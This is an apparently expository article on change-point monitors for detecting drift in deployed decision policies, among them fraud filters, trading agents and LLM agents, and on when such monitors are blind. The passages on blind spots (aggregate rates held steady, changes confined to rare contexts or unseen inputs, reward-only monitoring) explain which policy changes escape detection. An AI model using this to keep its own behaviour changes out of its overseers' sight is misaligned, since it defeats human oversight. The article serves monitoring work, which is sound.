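# Detecting policy drift with change-point monitors, and when the monitor is blind

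## Policies, drift and change points

A sequential decision system makes one decision after another as new information comes in. Examples include fraud filters at banks, trading agents and software agents that run on large language models. An institution normally validates such a system before relying on it, but the system's behaviour can change afterwards, sometimes without anyone at the institution knowing. Change-point detection is the branch of statistics that looks for such changes in a stream of data as the data arrive. A detector compares new data with data from a period known to be acceptable and raises an alarm when the two no longer match. Whether it catches a given change depends largely on what the stream contains and how the detector summarises it.

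### A policy and its log

A bank's fraud filter must approve or decline each payment. The *state*, written s, is the situation at that moment: the amount, the merchant, the device, the card's recent history, and whether a thief is holding the card. The filter has no direct access to that last fact, so it works from an *observation* o, the part of the state it receives. Its *action* a is to approve or decline. The *policy*, written π(a | o), is the rule that gives the probability of taking action a after observing o. These probabilities are all 0 or 1 for a filter with a fixed cutoff, while a language model that samples its wording has a random policy.

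Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, simulate a filter of this sort. In their cost table, a missed fraud costs 1 unit and a wrongly declined payment costs 0.1. If the filter's model estimates the probability of fraud as p, approving the payment costs p on average and declining costs 0.1 × (1 − p). Declining is cheaper once p exceeds 0.1/1.1, or about 0.091. The policy is the model that produces p together with the cutoff, so changing either one changes the policy.

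The *decision log* records each decision as a row with a time, some or all of the observation, the action, and the outcome if one arrives. For a fraud filter, the outcome is often a chargeback, which takes weeks to arrive. Institutions differ widely in how much of the log they let a monitor read.

### Policy drift and environment shift

*Policy drift* is a change in the policy itself, sudden or gradual, after validation. *Environment shift* is a change in the inputs, or in the consequences of actions, while the policy stays the same. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that keeps the two apart. They write the probability of everything that happens in one step as a product:

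p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

Here s′ is the next state and r is the reward or cost that follows. The third factor is the policy. The other four describe the environment: which situations come up, how they appear to the system, what happens next, and what reward or cost results.

Either side can cause the same symptom. Suppose the bank sorts payments by whether the customer has used the merchant before.

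| | Share of payments to new merchants | Declined, familiar merchants | Declined, new merchants | Overall decline rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validated period | 20% | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Environment shift | 40% | 5% | 30% | 15% |
| Policy drift | 20% | 5% | 55% | 15% |

In the middle row, customers have started shopping around, perhaps only because it is December, and the filter treats each kind of payment exactly as before. In the bottom row, the customers are the same, but the filter declines payments to new merchants at a much higher rate. The overall decline rate is 15% in both cases, so a monitor that tracks only that rate cannot tell them apart. Tracking the decline rate within each group does distinguish them, provided the groups capture what changed. Using observed data alone to work out which factor changed is hard in general, and Wibowo and colleagues leave it as an open question.

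### How a policy changes

Retraining is the most familiar way for a policy to drift. The institution refits the model on newer data, the estimates of p change, and some payments cross the cutoff. The operator knows the date of a retrain but often not its effect on individual decisions. Aldridge and Krawciw describe a hypothetical hedge fund whose trading model retrains every month and also depends on a licensed language model that the fund neither built nor controls. The fund may not know even the date when the language model changes.

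In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) define a silent update as a change to a deployed system that materially affects its behaviour and that the provider does not disclose. They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models. Two published a central table showing which dated version each general model name currently points to, and none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model in service was the one in the safety report. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" in use for nineteen months while moving it across ten releases. It listed those releases in its public notes, but a customer's software that called the model by that name would have run through all of them without an error.

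Such changes can be large. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites 2023 measurements in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, with no change of version. The measure counts only code that ran exactly as returned, so extra formatting around correct code would lower it just as broken code would. The drop is therefore good evidence that the behaviour changed, but weaker evidence that the model got worse at programming.

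The deployed policy can also change while the model's weights stay fixed. Abraham and Bucknall list system prompts (the standing instructions placed before a user's request), safety classifiers, document retrieval, access to tools and the routing of requests between models as sources of such change. It helps to decide in advance what counts as part of the policy. If the institution validated an agent together with its prompt and set of tools, editing the prompt or removing a tool is policy drift. If a tool starts returning different answers to the same call, that is a change in the environment.

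Learning in use is less tidy. Some systems adapt through their history of interaction alone, with every parameter frozen, and an agent that keeps notes from earlier sessions does something similar. If the observation o includes the whole memory, the rule π(a | o) has not changed and only its input has. If the log leaves the memory out, the same logged input now leads to different actions, and the record is indistinguishable from policy drift. For a monitor this second description is usually the relevant one, because the institution validated the behaviour with one set of memories and is now getting the behaviour with another. (Wibowo and colleagues use a narrower vocabulary. They do not count learning updates as a shift, and they reserve the policy entry in their taxonomy for changes of implementation such as reduced numerical precision. Both kinds alter the actions that a monitor has to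 compare with the validated ones.)

### The detection problem

From the log the monitor computes a number at each step, the *monitored statistic*, or works with the raw entries. Call the resulting sequence X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on. In the simplest version of the problem the terms are independent, and

- Xₙ follows a distribution f₀ when n < ν,
- Xₙ follows a different distribution f₁ when n ≥ ν.

The *change point* ν is unknown and may be infinite, in which case nothing ever changes. The monitor raises an alarm at time T. The only restriction on T is that the decision to raise the alarm at step n must use only X₁ to Xₙ. Statisticians call such a time a *stopping time*.

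If T < ν the alarm is a *false alarm*. If T ≥ ν, the *detection delay* is T − ν. A *missed change* needs one more ingredient, a deadline, since with enough patience a detector may raise an alarm long after the alarm has stopped being useful. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, work through a small example in which the data are random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and at step 500 the mean rises to 0.1. The rise is too small to find by looking at a plot. Adding a deadline of 200 steps to their example gives this timeline:

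| Step | Event |
|---|---|
| 112 | A detector with trigger level 1 raises an alarm. Nothing has changed yet: false alarm. |
| 500 | The mean rises from 0 to 0.1: change point. |
| 560 | A detector with trigger level 2 raises its first alarm: detection delay of 60 steps. |
| 700 | Deadline. A detector that has raised no alarm since step 500 has missed the change. |

The *trigger level* is the value of the statistic at which the alarm goes off. Lowering it shortens the delay but causes more false alarms, and the mathematical theory is mostly about finding the best tradeoff between the two.

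That theory grew out of factory quality control. Walter Shewhart's control charts, from the 1920s and 1930s, compare each new measurement with fixed limits and take no account of earlier ones. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed adding up evidence over successive measurements, which makes small persistent changes much easier to detect. In the early 1960s Albert Shiryaev treated the change point as random with a known prior distribution, as Polunchenko and Tartakovsky describe in *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011). He proved, for a geometric prior and independent data, that the best rule raises the alarm when the probability that the change has already happened passes a set level. Gary Lorden's 1971 approach did not use a prior. He considered all rules whose mean time to a false alarm exceeds a chosen value and judged them by their worst-case delay, as *Change, dependence,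 and discovery* (2025) recounts. Machine learning later developed its own literature on *concept drift*, which usually means a change in the incoming data or in the relation between inputs and correct labels. Concept drift is therefore mostly environment shift, in which the world changes and a fixed model becomes out of date.

### Language models as dependent sequences

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that deployed language models need these older methods, in a form broader than concept drift. Evaluations usually treat a prompt and its response as an isolated pair. In deployment, users choose their next prompt based on the last answer, tools return results that enter the context, and feedback affects later steps. Xie therefore records each interaction as a triple Xₜ = (Pₜ, Rₜ, Uₜ), for the prompt, the response and any feedback that follows,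 and treats the response as a draw from a distribution that depends on the prompt and the entire history up to that point.

The operator computes a score Zₜ from each triple for some property of interest, such as reliability or safety. The monitor raises an alarm the first time a detection statistic built from Z₁ to Zₜ exceeds a level b, which the operator sets using a normal period. In the simplest model, the scores follow F₀ before an unknown time and F₁ after it, as with the fraud filter. Xie thinks a change in the distribution of Zₜ *given the past* is more relevant for language models, because the scores are not independent. With the fraud filter, for example, a thief who tests forty stolen card numbers in ten minutes produces a run of declines with a single cause, but a detector that assumes independence counts them as forty separate pieces of evidence.

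Xie's article is a short discussion piece that reports no experiment, so it supports the framing more than any particular detector. The framing seems right, but it leaves two gaps for the operator to fill. First, the distribution of Zₜ depends on the prompts as well as the model, so an alarm alone does not distinguish policy drift from environment shift. Second, Xie says that no universal score exists, so the operator has to choose one, and the detector will miss changes in any aspect of the interaction that the score discards.

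### How much evidence each step carries

*Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures how quickly data can separate one distribution from another. Take the decline rates from the table above: 10% in the validated period and 15% after the change. When the filter declines a payment, that event is 0.15/0.10 = 1.5 times as likely under the new behaviour as under the old. When it approves one, the ratio is 0.85/0.90, or about 0.94. Taking natural logarithms turns the ratios into evidence that adds up from one payment to the next: +0.405 for each decline and −0.057 for each approval. The divergence is the average of these amounts when the new behaviour is in force:

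D(f₁ ‖ f₀) = 0.15 × 0.405 + 0.85 × (−0.057) ≈ 0.012 per payment

This average is the *information rate* of the change. Under the old behaviour the same calculation gives 0.10 × 0.405 + 0.90 × (−0.057) ≈ −0.011, so the running total tends to fall before the change and rise after it. Xie and colleagues note that detection algorithms rely on this switch from a negative to a positive average.

At the low information rate of 0.012, it takes around 565 payments on average for the accumulated evidence to reach ln 1,000, about 6.9, and so favour the new behaviour by 1,000 to 1. If the decline rate had risen to 30% instead, the information rate would be 0.154 and about 45 payments would be enough. That change in the decline rate is four times as large, but the evidence accumulates more than twelve times as fast.

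The same arithmetic applies to the example with the shifted mean. A rise of 0.1 in the mean of standard normal noise has an information rate of 0.1²/2 = 0.005 per step, so sixty steps contribute 0.3 on average, while the trigger level was 2. The detector reached that level in that single run mostly by luck, and a typical delay would be considerably longer.

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In that case no quantity of data separates them.

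### Two meanings of an unmonitored change

Aldridge and Krawciw build their simulations around a "known, unmonitored change point", meaning that the designers know the date of the change but do not give it to the monitor. This is the ordinary detection problem, and customers face it with most vendor updates. In the trading version of the simulation, a policy becomes six times as sensitive to costs at period 300 out of 500. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a real case from March 2023, when developers noticed that GPT-4 was following instructions differently. The change came to light through forum posts about 168 hours after it began, and no monitoring alert had fired. A suitable statistic might have detected it sooner.

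A change can also go unmonitored because no statistic tracks the behaviour that changed. This is a *blind spot*, and waiting longer does not help detect the change. *RADE* (2026), a framework for routing and escalating requests to language models, proposes comparing consecutive versions of a system by the share of test requests on which the type of outcome (answer, abstain, escalate or authorise an action) differs. *RADE* also states that this measure cannot detect a change in what an answer contains. If an assistant gives the right dose in one version and a wrong one in the next, the measure records no change because both outcomes are answers.

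In a subtler case from the fraud simulation, the filter's score begins to react, after a retrain, to membership of a customer segment unrelated to fraud. The bank then resets the cutoff to keep the overall decline rate at its validated level of 12.5%, which Aldridge and Krawciw describe as standard practice. Wrongful declines rise from 11% to 25% among legitimate customers in the segment and fall to 5% among everyone else. For a monitor that follows the overall decline rate, the information rate of this change is exactly zero, because the reset holds that rate constant. Fraud losses rise from 0.023 to 0.024 per transaction, which is well inside the normal variation between batches, so a monitor that follows losses is also blind in practice, even though the divergence is not quite zero.

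Wibowo and colleagues use a robot with a camera to show where exact blind spots come from. At first, the robot starts on the left with probability 0.7 and the camera shows the true side. Later, it starts on the left with probability 0.3 and the camera image is mirrored. The camera reports "left" with probability 0.7 both times, so a log of camera readings does not reveal either change. A log that also recorded the robot's true position would reveal them, because the probability of being on the left and observing "left" drops from 0.7 to 0. They argue that changes to different factors of the one-step formula cannot cancel in the full joint distribution, and can only appear to cancel when part of the interaction is missing from the record.

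## How much a decision log reveals about a policy change

In the robot example, two changes did not show up in a log of camera readings because the log left out the robot's true position. Logs of real systems always leave something out, and it is easiest to measure how much an omission hides by comparing the log with one that includes everything relevant.

### Why the environment drops out

Take n consecutive decisions and multiply the one-step formula over all of them. Under the validated policy π₀, the probability of the whole sequence is

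P₀ = p(s₁) · ∏ₜ p(oₜ | sₜ) · π₀(aₜ | oₜ) · p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) · p(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Now let a new policy π₁ take over while the environment stays the same. The probability P₁ of the same sequence has π₁ where P₀ has π₀, and everything else is identical. Each environment factor appears once above the line in P₁/P₀ and once below it, so it cancels. After taking logarithms, what remains is

log(P₁/P₀) = Σₜ log [π₁(aₜ | oₜ) / π₀(aₜ | oₜ)]

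To check whether its filter has changed, a bank doesn't need to model how customers shop or how thieves operate, or to know the hidden part of the state. The probability of the log is the long product summed over every possible sequence of hidden states. The policy factors depend only on observations and actions, so they are the same in every term and factor out of the sum. The remaining sum cancels as before.

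The outcomes cancel too, so once the log holds every observation and action, chargebacks add no evidence about whether the policy changed, though they matter a great deal for judging whether a change did harm. All of this requires the log to record everything the policy uses. If the filter uses the customer's device and the log omits it, the policy factors can no longer be moved outside the sum.

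The same cancellation works for the language-model interactions that Xie describes, even though the prompts there depend on earlier answers. As long as users respond to a given history as they did before, the probability of the next prompt given that history cancels. The remaining ratio compares how likely each response was under the new and old systems, given the prompt and the history. Xie notes that these probabilities may reflect the decoding rule and the retrieval system as well as the model, so the ratio can show that the system changed but not which part.

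In *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes*, Banerjee, Liu and How (2016) study the opposite case, in which the policy stays the same and the environment changes. The policy factors then cancel in the likelihood ratio, leaving the ratios of the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a). A log with states, observations and actions can therefore support separate running totals for policy drift and environment shift. The bank's overall decline rate could not separate the two. If the policy and the environment change at once, both sets of factors stay in the likelihood ratio, and in a reduced log one change can mask the other.

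### The information rate of a policy change

After the change, the sum of log ratios grows at an average speed that depends on how much the policies differ and how often the difference comes up:

I = Σₒ d₁(o) · D(π₁(· | o) ‖ π₀(· | o))

Here d₁(o) is the long-run share of decisions in which the new policy receives observation o, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies' action probabilities at that observation. *Quickest change detection with unknown parameters* (2021) uses the same construction for Markov chains, sequences in which the next state depends only on the current one. It averages the divergence between next-step distributions over the chain's long-run state frequencies.

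The weights come from the new policy because it produces the data. Suppose an update changes how a software agent behaves when it holds administrator rights. If the validated agent held those rights in 1 session in 1,000 and the updated agent obtains them in 1 in 20, the change in behavior gets a weight of 1 in 20. If the update instead made the agent avoid administrator rights, the weight would shrink, and the log would contain less evidence about how the agent now uses them.

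A larger I allows an earlier alarm. Banerjee and colleagues explain that when false alarms are rare, the best achievable delay is roughly ln(average run length)/I. The average run length is the mean time to the first alarm if nothing has changed. If it is one million decisions, the numerator is ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8.

The formula also gives the exact condition for blindness with a full log. Because only identical distributions have zero divergence, a fact that *Learning to Detect an Odd Markov Arm* (2019) also applies to divergences weighted by state frequencies, I is zero exactly when π₁ and π₀ agree at every observation that the new policy keeps meeting. If they agree at every observation it ever meets, the two policies produce logs with the same distribution and no detector of any design can separate them. (A difference confined to a start-up phase yields a finite amount of evidence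 and then no more, so its long-run rate is also zero.)

Suppose an update makes a trading agent sell everything if the market falls by 10% in a day. A log of calm trading, however long, contains no evidence of this change. To find it, someone has to show the agent such a fall, either by replaying its decisions on altered inputs or by sending it a probe.

At the other extreme, a single row can show that the policy has changed. If the new policy takes an action to which the old one gave probability zero, the log ratio is infinite. This can happen with a fraud filter that has a fixed cutoff, because it always makes the same decision on the same input. If a retrain flips 1 decision in 1,000, the first flipped decision arrives after 1,000 payments on average. A bank with the complete inputs and an exact copy of the old filter could recognise that decision at once, with no risk of a false alarm.

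### What a summary can lose

Few monitors work with complete logs. They read a daily decline rate, a risk score or a count of complaints, each of which is a function of the log. The *data-processing inequality* limits what such a function can deliver. If the log X has distribution P₀ before the change and P₁ after it, and the monitor reads Y = g(X), with the same rule g throughout, then

D(P₁ʸ ‖ P₀ʸ) ≤ D(P₁ˣ ‖ P₀ˣ)

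where the superscripts mark the distributions of Y and X. No summary carries more information about the change than the log it came from.

A summary of a decision log can reveal less about a policy change than the full log, because many different logs produce the same summary. The likelihood ratio of a summary value is the average of the likelihood ratios of the logs that produce it, weighted by their probability under the old policy. In that average, logs that favour the new policy offset logs that favour the old one. The summary keeps all of the log's information about the change only when all the logs that produce a given value have the same likelihood ratio.

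The loss can be total. Suppose half of a bank's payments are domestic and half are foreign, and the filter declines 10% of each. After a retrain, it declines 15% of foreign payments and 5% of domestic ones. With the type of payment in the log, the information rate is

½ × 0.0122 + ½ × 0.0167 ≈ 0.0145 per payment

which corresponds to a delay of about 950 payments at an average run length of one million. The overall decline rate is still 10%, and its information rate is zero. A bank that resets its cutoff to hold the overall rate steady produces this kind of cancellation on purpose.

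The inequality also applies to the detector, because an alarm is itself a summary of the data. *Bandit Quickest Changepoint Detection* (2021) uses this to reason about detection delay. Its proof reduces all the data the detector has received to whether the alarm came within m steps of the change. The divergence between the distributions of that outcome with and without a change cannot exceed the divergence between the corresponding distributions of the data. A better algorithm can use more of the information in its input, but it cannot recover what an earlier summary removed.

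### Four levels of access

In practice, the institution's contract with the vendor and its own logging decide which summary the monitor gets.

| Access | What the monitor reads | Example of a change it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate rates | The overall share of each action | More declines for one group, fewer for another |
| Outcomes | Losses, complaints or rewards | A switch between actions with similar results |
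| Input-action pairs | Each observation with the action taken | A change that depends on a field missing from the log |
| Action probabilities | The same pairs, plus the probability of each possible action | A change on inputs that never arrive |

Outcomes are often the easiest data to justify collecting, since the institution cares about them, but the environment adds noise to them. For example, a trading agent sends orders to two venues, where orders go badly 2% and 3% of the time, respectively. An update raises the second venue's share of orders from 10% to 50%. If the log records the venue, the information rate is 0.51 per order, and the delay formula gives about 27 orders. If the log records only whether each order went badly, the monitor has to detect a rise from 2.1% to 2.5%. The information rate is then 0.00037 per order, and the same formula gives about 38,000 orders. If both venues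 had the same failure rate, the switch would not change the outcomes the monitor receives, even if the second venue were leaking the orders to competitors.

*Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change* (2023) describes a detector that uses only rewards. It accumulates departures from the normal average reward, less a tolerance that the operator sets. The detector needs no model of the system, but it cannot detect a policy change that leaves the distribution of rewards unchanged. Banerjee and colleagues consider states and actions more informative than rewards unless only the reward function changes. Their remark concerns changes in the environment, but the argument for using states and actions is even stronger for policy changes, because the outcome terms cancel from the full likelihood ratio.

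Input-action pairs reveal almost as much as the complete log, provided the recorded inputs include everything that drives the policy. If a field is missing, changes can again offset each other within each recorded category. A language model customer may also store every prompt and response but be unable to calculate how probable a response was under the old model. The likelihood ratio then exists, but the customer can't compute it and has to use a score instead, to which the data-processing inequality applies.

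Action probabilities carry more information than a log of actions, because each action is only a random draw from them. Suppose a randomized filter declines a certain kind of payment with probability 2%, and an update raises this to 4%. From the decisions alone, the information rate is 0.0079 per payment of that kind, so detecting the change takes about 1,700 such payments. If the log includes the probabilities, one payment is enough to detect it, as long as the monitor also knows what probability the old policy would have assigned for the same input and numerical noise is smaller than the difference. Vendors do not always provide these probabilities. Xie recommends designing procedures around the observable record first and treating a model's internal quantities as an optional refinement, because deployed systems often don't expose them.

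### A change in a rare context

Aggregation is especially costly when a change affects only a small part of the traffic. Suppose a filter declines 10% of payments everywhere. After an update it declines 50% of payments in one context, such as a particular type of merchant, that makes up 1% of cases. With the context in the log, the information rate is

0.01 × [0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9)] = 0.01 × 0.511 ≈ 0.0051 per case

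Without it, the monitor sees the overall decline rate go from 10.0% to 10.4%, and the rate is

0.104 × ln(0.104/0.1) + 0.896 × ln(0.896/0.9) ≈ 0.00009 per case

At an average run length of one million, the delay formula gives about 2,700 cases with the context and about 157,000 without it.

Counting declines over 10,000 cases helps explain why the change is easier to detect when the log records the context. The change adds 40 declines on average, all in the 100 cases where the context occurs. In those cases, the expected number of declines rises from 10 to 50, and the standard deviation before the change is 3. In the pooled count, the expected number rises from 1,000 to 1,040, and the standard deviation is 30. The increase is therefore about 13 standard deviations within the context but only about 1.3 in the pooled count. The 9,900 unaffected cases add noise to the pooled count, but when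 the log records the context, each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and so provides no evidence either way.

The gap widens as the context gets rarer:

| Context's share of cases | Rate, context in the log | Delay formula | Rate, pooled declines only | Delay formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.051 | 270 | 0.0080 | 1,700 |
| 1% | 0.0051 | 2,700 | 0.00009 | 157,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.00051 | 27,000 | 0.0000009 | 15.6 million |

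With the context in the log, the information rate is the context's share q times a constant, so a context that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long. In the pooled data, the decline rate moves by only q × 0.4, and for small shifts the divergence grows with the square of the shift:

I ≈ (q × 0.4)² / (2 × 0.1 × 0.9)

The square arises because a small shift makes some observations slightly more likely and others slightly less likely, and to a first approximation their contributions cancel. A policy change in a context that is ten times rarer therefore takes about a hundred times as long to detect.

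The delay formula is an approximation that overstates the delay for very weak changes, and a detector tuned exactly to a run length of one million would narrow the gap somewhat. The formula breaks down in the last row, where the delay of 15.6 million cases is longer than the average time to a false alarm. An alarm would almost certainly come by chance before the evidence built up, so in practice a pooled monitor with this setting cannot detect a change of that size.

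The comparison somewhat overstates the detailed log's advantage because it assumes that the monitor is already watching the right context. Having to search all the contexts lengthens the delay, though much less than pooling them does. Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Quickest Causal Change Point Detection by Adaptive Intervention*, run one detector for each of p variables and raise an alarm when any of them fires. To control false alarms, they raise the trigger level from log(run length) to log(run length) + log p. With 100 contexts, this would raise the trigger level from 13.8 to 18.4 and the delay from 2,700 cases to about 3,600.

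A log of contexts summarizes the full inputs. If the filter has a fixed cutoff, its 10% decline rate within the context looks random only because the log omits the details that decide each case. To raise that rate to 50%, the update must flip at least 40% of the decisions in the context, or 0.4% of all decisions. A monitor with the complete inputs and a copy of the old filter would find the first flipped decision within 250 cases on average.

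### Choosing what to observe

The methods described so far all use *passive monitoring*, which relies only on data from the system's normal operation. A monitor that can influence the data may be able to raise the information rate.

A system can adjust its own behaviour to help detect a change in its environment. Banerjee and colleagues note that their information number depends on the policy in use, and that the policy with the best rewards may not be the one that detects a change fastest. They show that ignoring this conflict can greatly reduce reward, and propose a rule that switches strategy at two thresholds. *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change* defines a "best QCD policy" (QCD stands for quickest change detection) as the one under which a given detector finds the change soonest. An institution monitoring for policy drift can't adjust the system's actions this way, because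 those actions are what it is testing. It can still choose some of the inputs and which rows of the log to read.

Xu and Zhang calculate how much an intervention can help in a simple setting. Each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise, and a change alters one of the weights by Δ. An intervention holds one variable at a value c, regardless of its causes. If the held variable is the cause whose weight changed, the change shifts the mean of the affected variable by Δc, so with noise of standard deviation σ the information rate is (Δc/σ)²/2 per step. With Δ = 0.1 and σ = 1, the rate is 0.01 if the cause fluctuates naturally with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and 0.5 if it is held at 10.

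The wrong intervention can hide the change. Holding the variable at the end of the changed link cuts that link, so the data have the same distribution before and after the change. If the change is in a variable's own mean or variance, holding that variable also hides it, and no other intervention helps. Since the monitor doesn't know in advance which link will change, Xu and Zhang estimate from recent data how much information each possible intervention gives. They usually apply the one with the highest estimate, but sometimes choose at random to keep the estimates accurate. They prove that the resulting detection delay approaches log(run length) divided by the largest available information rate as false alarms become rarer. In simulations with up to 12 variables, their methods beat the same detectors with no interventions and with random ones.

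These results assume a linear system with a known causal graph, no hidden common causes, and no penalty for extreme interventions. A large language model comes with no such graph. The algorithm carries over less well than the qualitative lesson, which is that an unusual input can amplify the effect of a change in how a policy weighs that input, while overwriting the action destroys the evidence of the change. If a bank logs only the final decision after human review, it loses this evidence in every case where the reviewer replaced the filter's decision.

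The opposite problem is reading less of the stream, which matters when each reading costs money, for instance because an expert grades the responses. Reading a random quarter of the rows cuts the information rate to a quarter and makes the delay about four times as long. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2012) does much better by using the data read so far to choose when to read next. Its detector keeps a running total of the evidence for a change and stops reading when the total falls below zero, which means that recent data fit "no change" better. The further below zero the total falls, the longer the pause. In tests on normally distributed data whose mean rises from 0 to 0.75, reading half of the data before the change added little delay, and reading a quarter added about 6 steps. This added delay stays the same as the operator makes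 false alarms rarer, whereas the added delay from random sampling grows. Each pause needs a maximum length to bound the worst-case delay, because a change could begin just as a very long pause does. *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Sampling Control* (Hou, Bidkhori and Banerjee, 2024) extends the approach to cases where the operator knows only a family of possible new distributions, provided that one member of the family is hardest to detect in a precise sense.

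When a stream has many parts, which rows a reviewer reads matters more than how many. In the rare-context example, a reviewer with time for 1% of the cases loses no information by reading only cases from the affected context, but loses 99% of it by drawing cases at random. Because the affected context is unknown, the reviewer has to divide the time between searching for it and following up on suspicious results. *Learning Where to Look* (2026) approaches this kind of problem with upper confidence bounds, a standard method for balancing exploration against the use of existing knowledge. *FAST* (2026) treats a case in which each observation is a whole curve and the monitor can measure it at only a few points.

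Some changes also require the monitor to read several streams together. *Round Robin Active Sequential Change Detection for Dependent Multi-Channel Data* (2024) covers changes in the correlation between data sources when a monitor can sample only some of them at a time. Suppose two trading agents each buy on half of all days, independently of each other, and after an update they always buy on the same days. Each agent's own buying pattern is unchanged, so a monitor can detect the change only by comparing both agents' decisions on the same days.

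## Statistics computed from logged decisions

A monitor turns the log into one number per step, usually by summarising a window of recent rows. If the operator knew the new policy in advance, the likelihood ratio would be the best number. Operators rarely know it, so they choose a statistic that stays steady under the validated policy and shifts under the changes they want to detect. Rewards are the easiest data to start with because most systems already record them.

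### Falling rewards

Reinforcement learning trains agents by reward and often divides a task into *episodes*, runs of fixed length that each start afresh. Greenberg and Mannor (2021), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, built a test for whether a trained agent's rewards have started to decline. The operator records the agent's rewards over many trusted episodes and compares new rewards with that record.

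Standard tests assume that measurements are independent and come from one distribution. Rewards within an episode break both assumptions. In HalfCheetah, one of the test tasks, a simulated two-dimensional animal has to run as fast as it can. Its rewards are noisier at some points of the run than at others, and a stumble can lower the rewards of many later steps. In 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, Greenberg and Mannor measured correlations that lasted hundreds of steps.

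They deal with this by treating the whole episode as a single observation with T entries. Separate episodes are independent copies of each other, so the trusted record gives an estimate of the mean reward at each step and of the covariance matrix Σ₀ between steps. Suppose that deterioration lowers the mean at every step by the same amount ε. If the rewards are normally distributed, the most powerful test for a given false-alarm probability compares a weighted sum with a limit:

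s = **1**ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ X

Here X is the list of rewards in the episode and **1** is a list of ones. When the steps are uncorrelated, each reward gets a weight of one over its variance.

Take an episode of two uncorrelated steps with variances 1 and 100. A fall of ε at both steps lowers the plain sum by 2ε, against a standard deviation of about 10. The weighted sum X₁ + 0.01X₂ falls by 1.01ε, against a standard deviation of about 1. The information rate is 0.505ε² per episode for the weighted sum and 0.020ε² for the plain one, so the plain sum needs about 25 times as many episodes. In general the ratio of the two rates is

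G² = (**1**ᵀΣ₀⁻¹**1**)(**1**ᵀΣ₀**1**)/T²

which is never below 1. Greenberg and Mannor prove that, over long stretches of data, the weighted test is at least as powerful as the plain mean even when the rewards are not normal.

The example also shows how extra data can make a poor statistic worse. The first step alone would give a signal of ε against a standard deviation of 1, but adding the noisy second step with equal weight makes that signal hard to detect. Greenberg and Mannor saw this effect in some HalfCheetah scenarios, where tests that ignored the differences in variance did better on the first 100 steps than on a full episode, or even on ten episodes.

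To set the limit, they join randomly drawn reference episodes end to end and run the test along this artificial record as they would in use. They note the most extreme result, repeat this many times, and set the limit so that 5% of the runs would raise an alarm. They draw whole episodes because low rewards tend to occur together. Drawing single steps would separate them, so the sums would seem to vary less than they do and the limit would be too tight. The simulated runs include every test the monitor will carry out (40 per episode in HalfCheetah, over two window lengths), so the limit allows for repeated testing. When nothing had changed, the false alarm rate was close to the intended 5% per run of 30 or 50 episodes.

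They then altered three simulated tasks: HalfCheetah, a pendulum that the agent must hold upright, and a humanoid that must walk without falling. They ran each alteration 100 times. When they raised the penalty for applying force, their tests detected every change, usually within a few episodes. The plain mean, a standard multivariate test and a version of Page's 1954 method missed most of these changes. In the pendulum task, the plain mean detected nothing even when they tripled the penalty. In HalfCheetah, a five-episode window was enough to detect a 30% rise in the penalty quickly, but detecting a 10% rise required a fifty-episode window.

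The weights can also hide harmful changes. In the two-step example, a change that raises the first reward by 1 and lowers the second by 100 leaves X₁ + 0.01X₂ unchanged, although the agent loses 99 per episode. Lengthening the pendulum's pole had a similar effect, with some rewards falling while the heavily weighted ones rose slightly. In that task the variances of different steps differ by up to five orders of magnitude, and the weighted test failed. A variant that adds up only the worst 90% of the weighted time steps worked for stronger gravity in HalfCheetah but still failed in the pendulum case. Running the variant alongside the plain mean and the multivariate test, with a joint limit, did work. This combination never performed much worse than the best of its three parts.

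All of these experiments changed the environment and kept the agent fixed. The same arithmetic applies to rewards from an agent whose policy has drifted, but a fall in reward does not show whether the environment or the policy changed. The test also detects only falls in reward.

### Later detectors for agents

*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces reward monitoring to earlier work by Salkham and Cahill on traffic control, which tracked a moving average of rewards. The paper also notes that when one agent in a team changes its policy, this alters the observations and rewards of the others. A fall in one agent's reward may therefore be due to a partner's drift. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead uses change points to decide which stretch of past data an agent should learn from.

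Newer detectors mostly monitor other statistics alongside reward or instead of it. In *The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026), a monitor that follows individual transitions detected disturbances after a median of 42 observation windows, compared with 184 for a reward monitor, over 168 trials. The reward monitor was slower because performance has to deteriorate for some time before the total reward changes. The comparison used limits of three standard deviations, and a reward test with Greenberg and Mannor's weights might have narrowed the gap.

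*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses only two numbers per episode, the mean and a measure of similarity to a summary of the training data. It reports accuracy about 5 percentage points above strong baselines with roughly 1/600 of the computation. Such scores depend on the disturbances in the benchmark. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that leading detectors failed on disturbances that are correlated over time, and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) reports that most benchmarks still use image classifiers or static datasets. This literature is mainly about unfamiliar conditions, so it gives limited guidance to an institution choosing a detector for policy drift.

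### A trading policy that overreacts to cost

The synthetic trading policy of Aldridge and Krawciw shows how a policy can change a great deal without an obvious loss of reward. In each period the policy receives a cost shock c, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and other inputs η, which are normal with standard deviation 0.5. It then trades the amount

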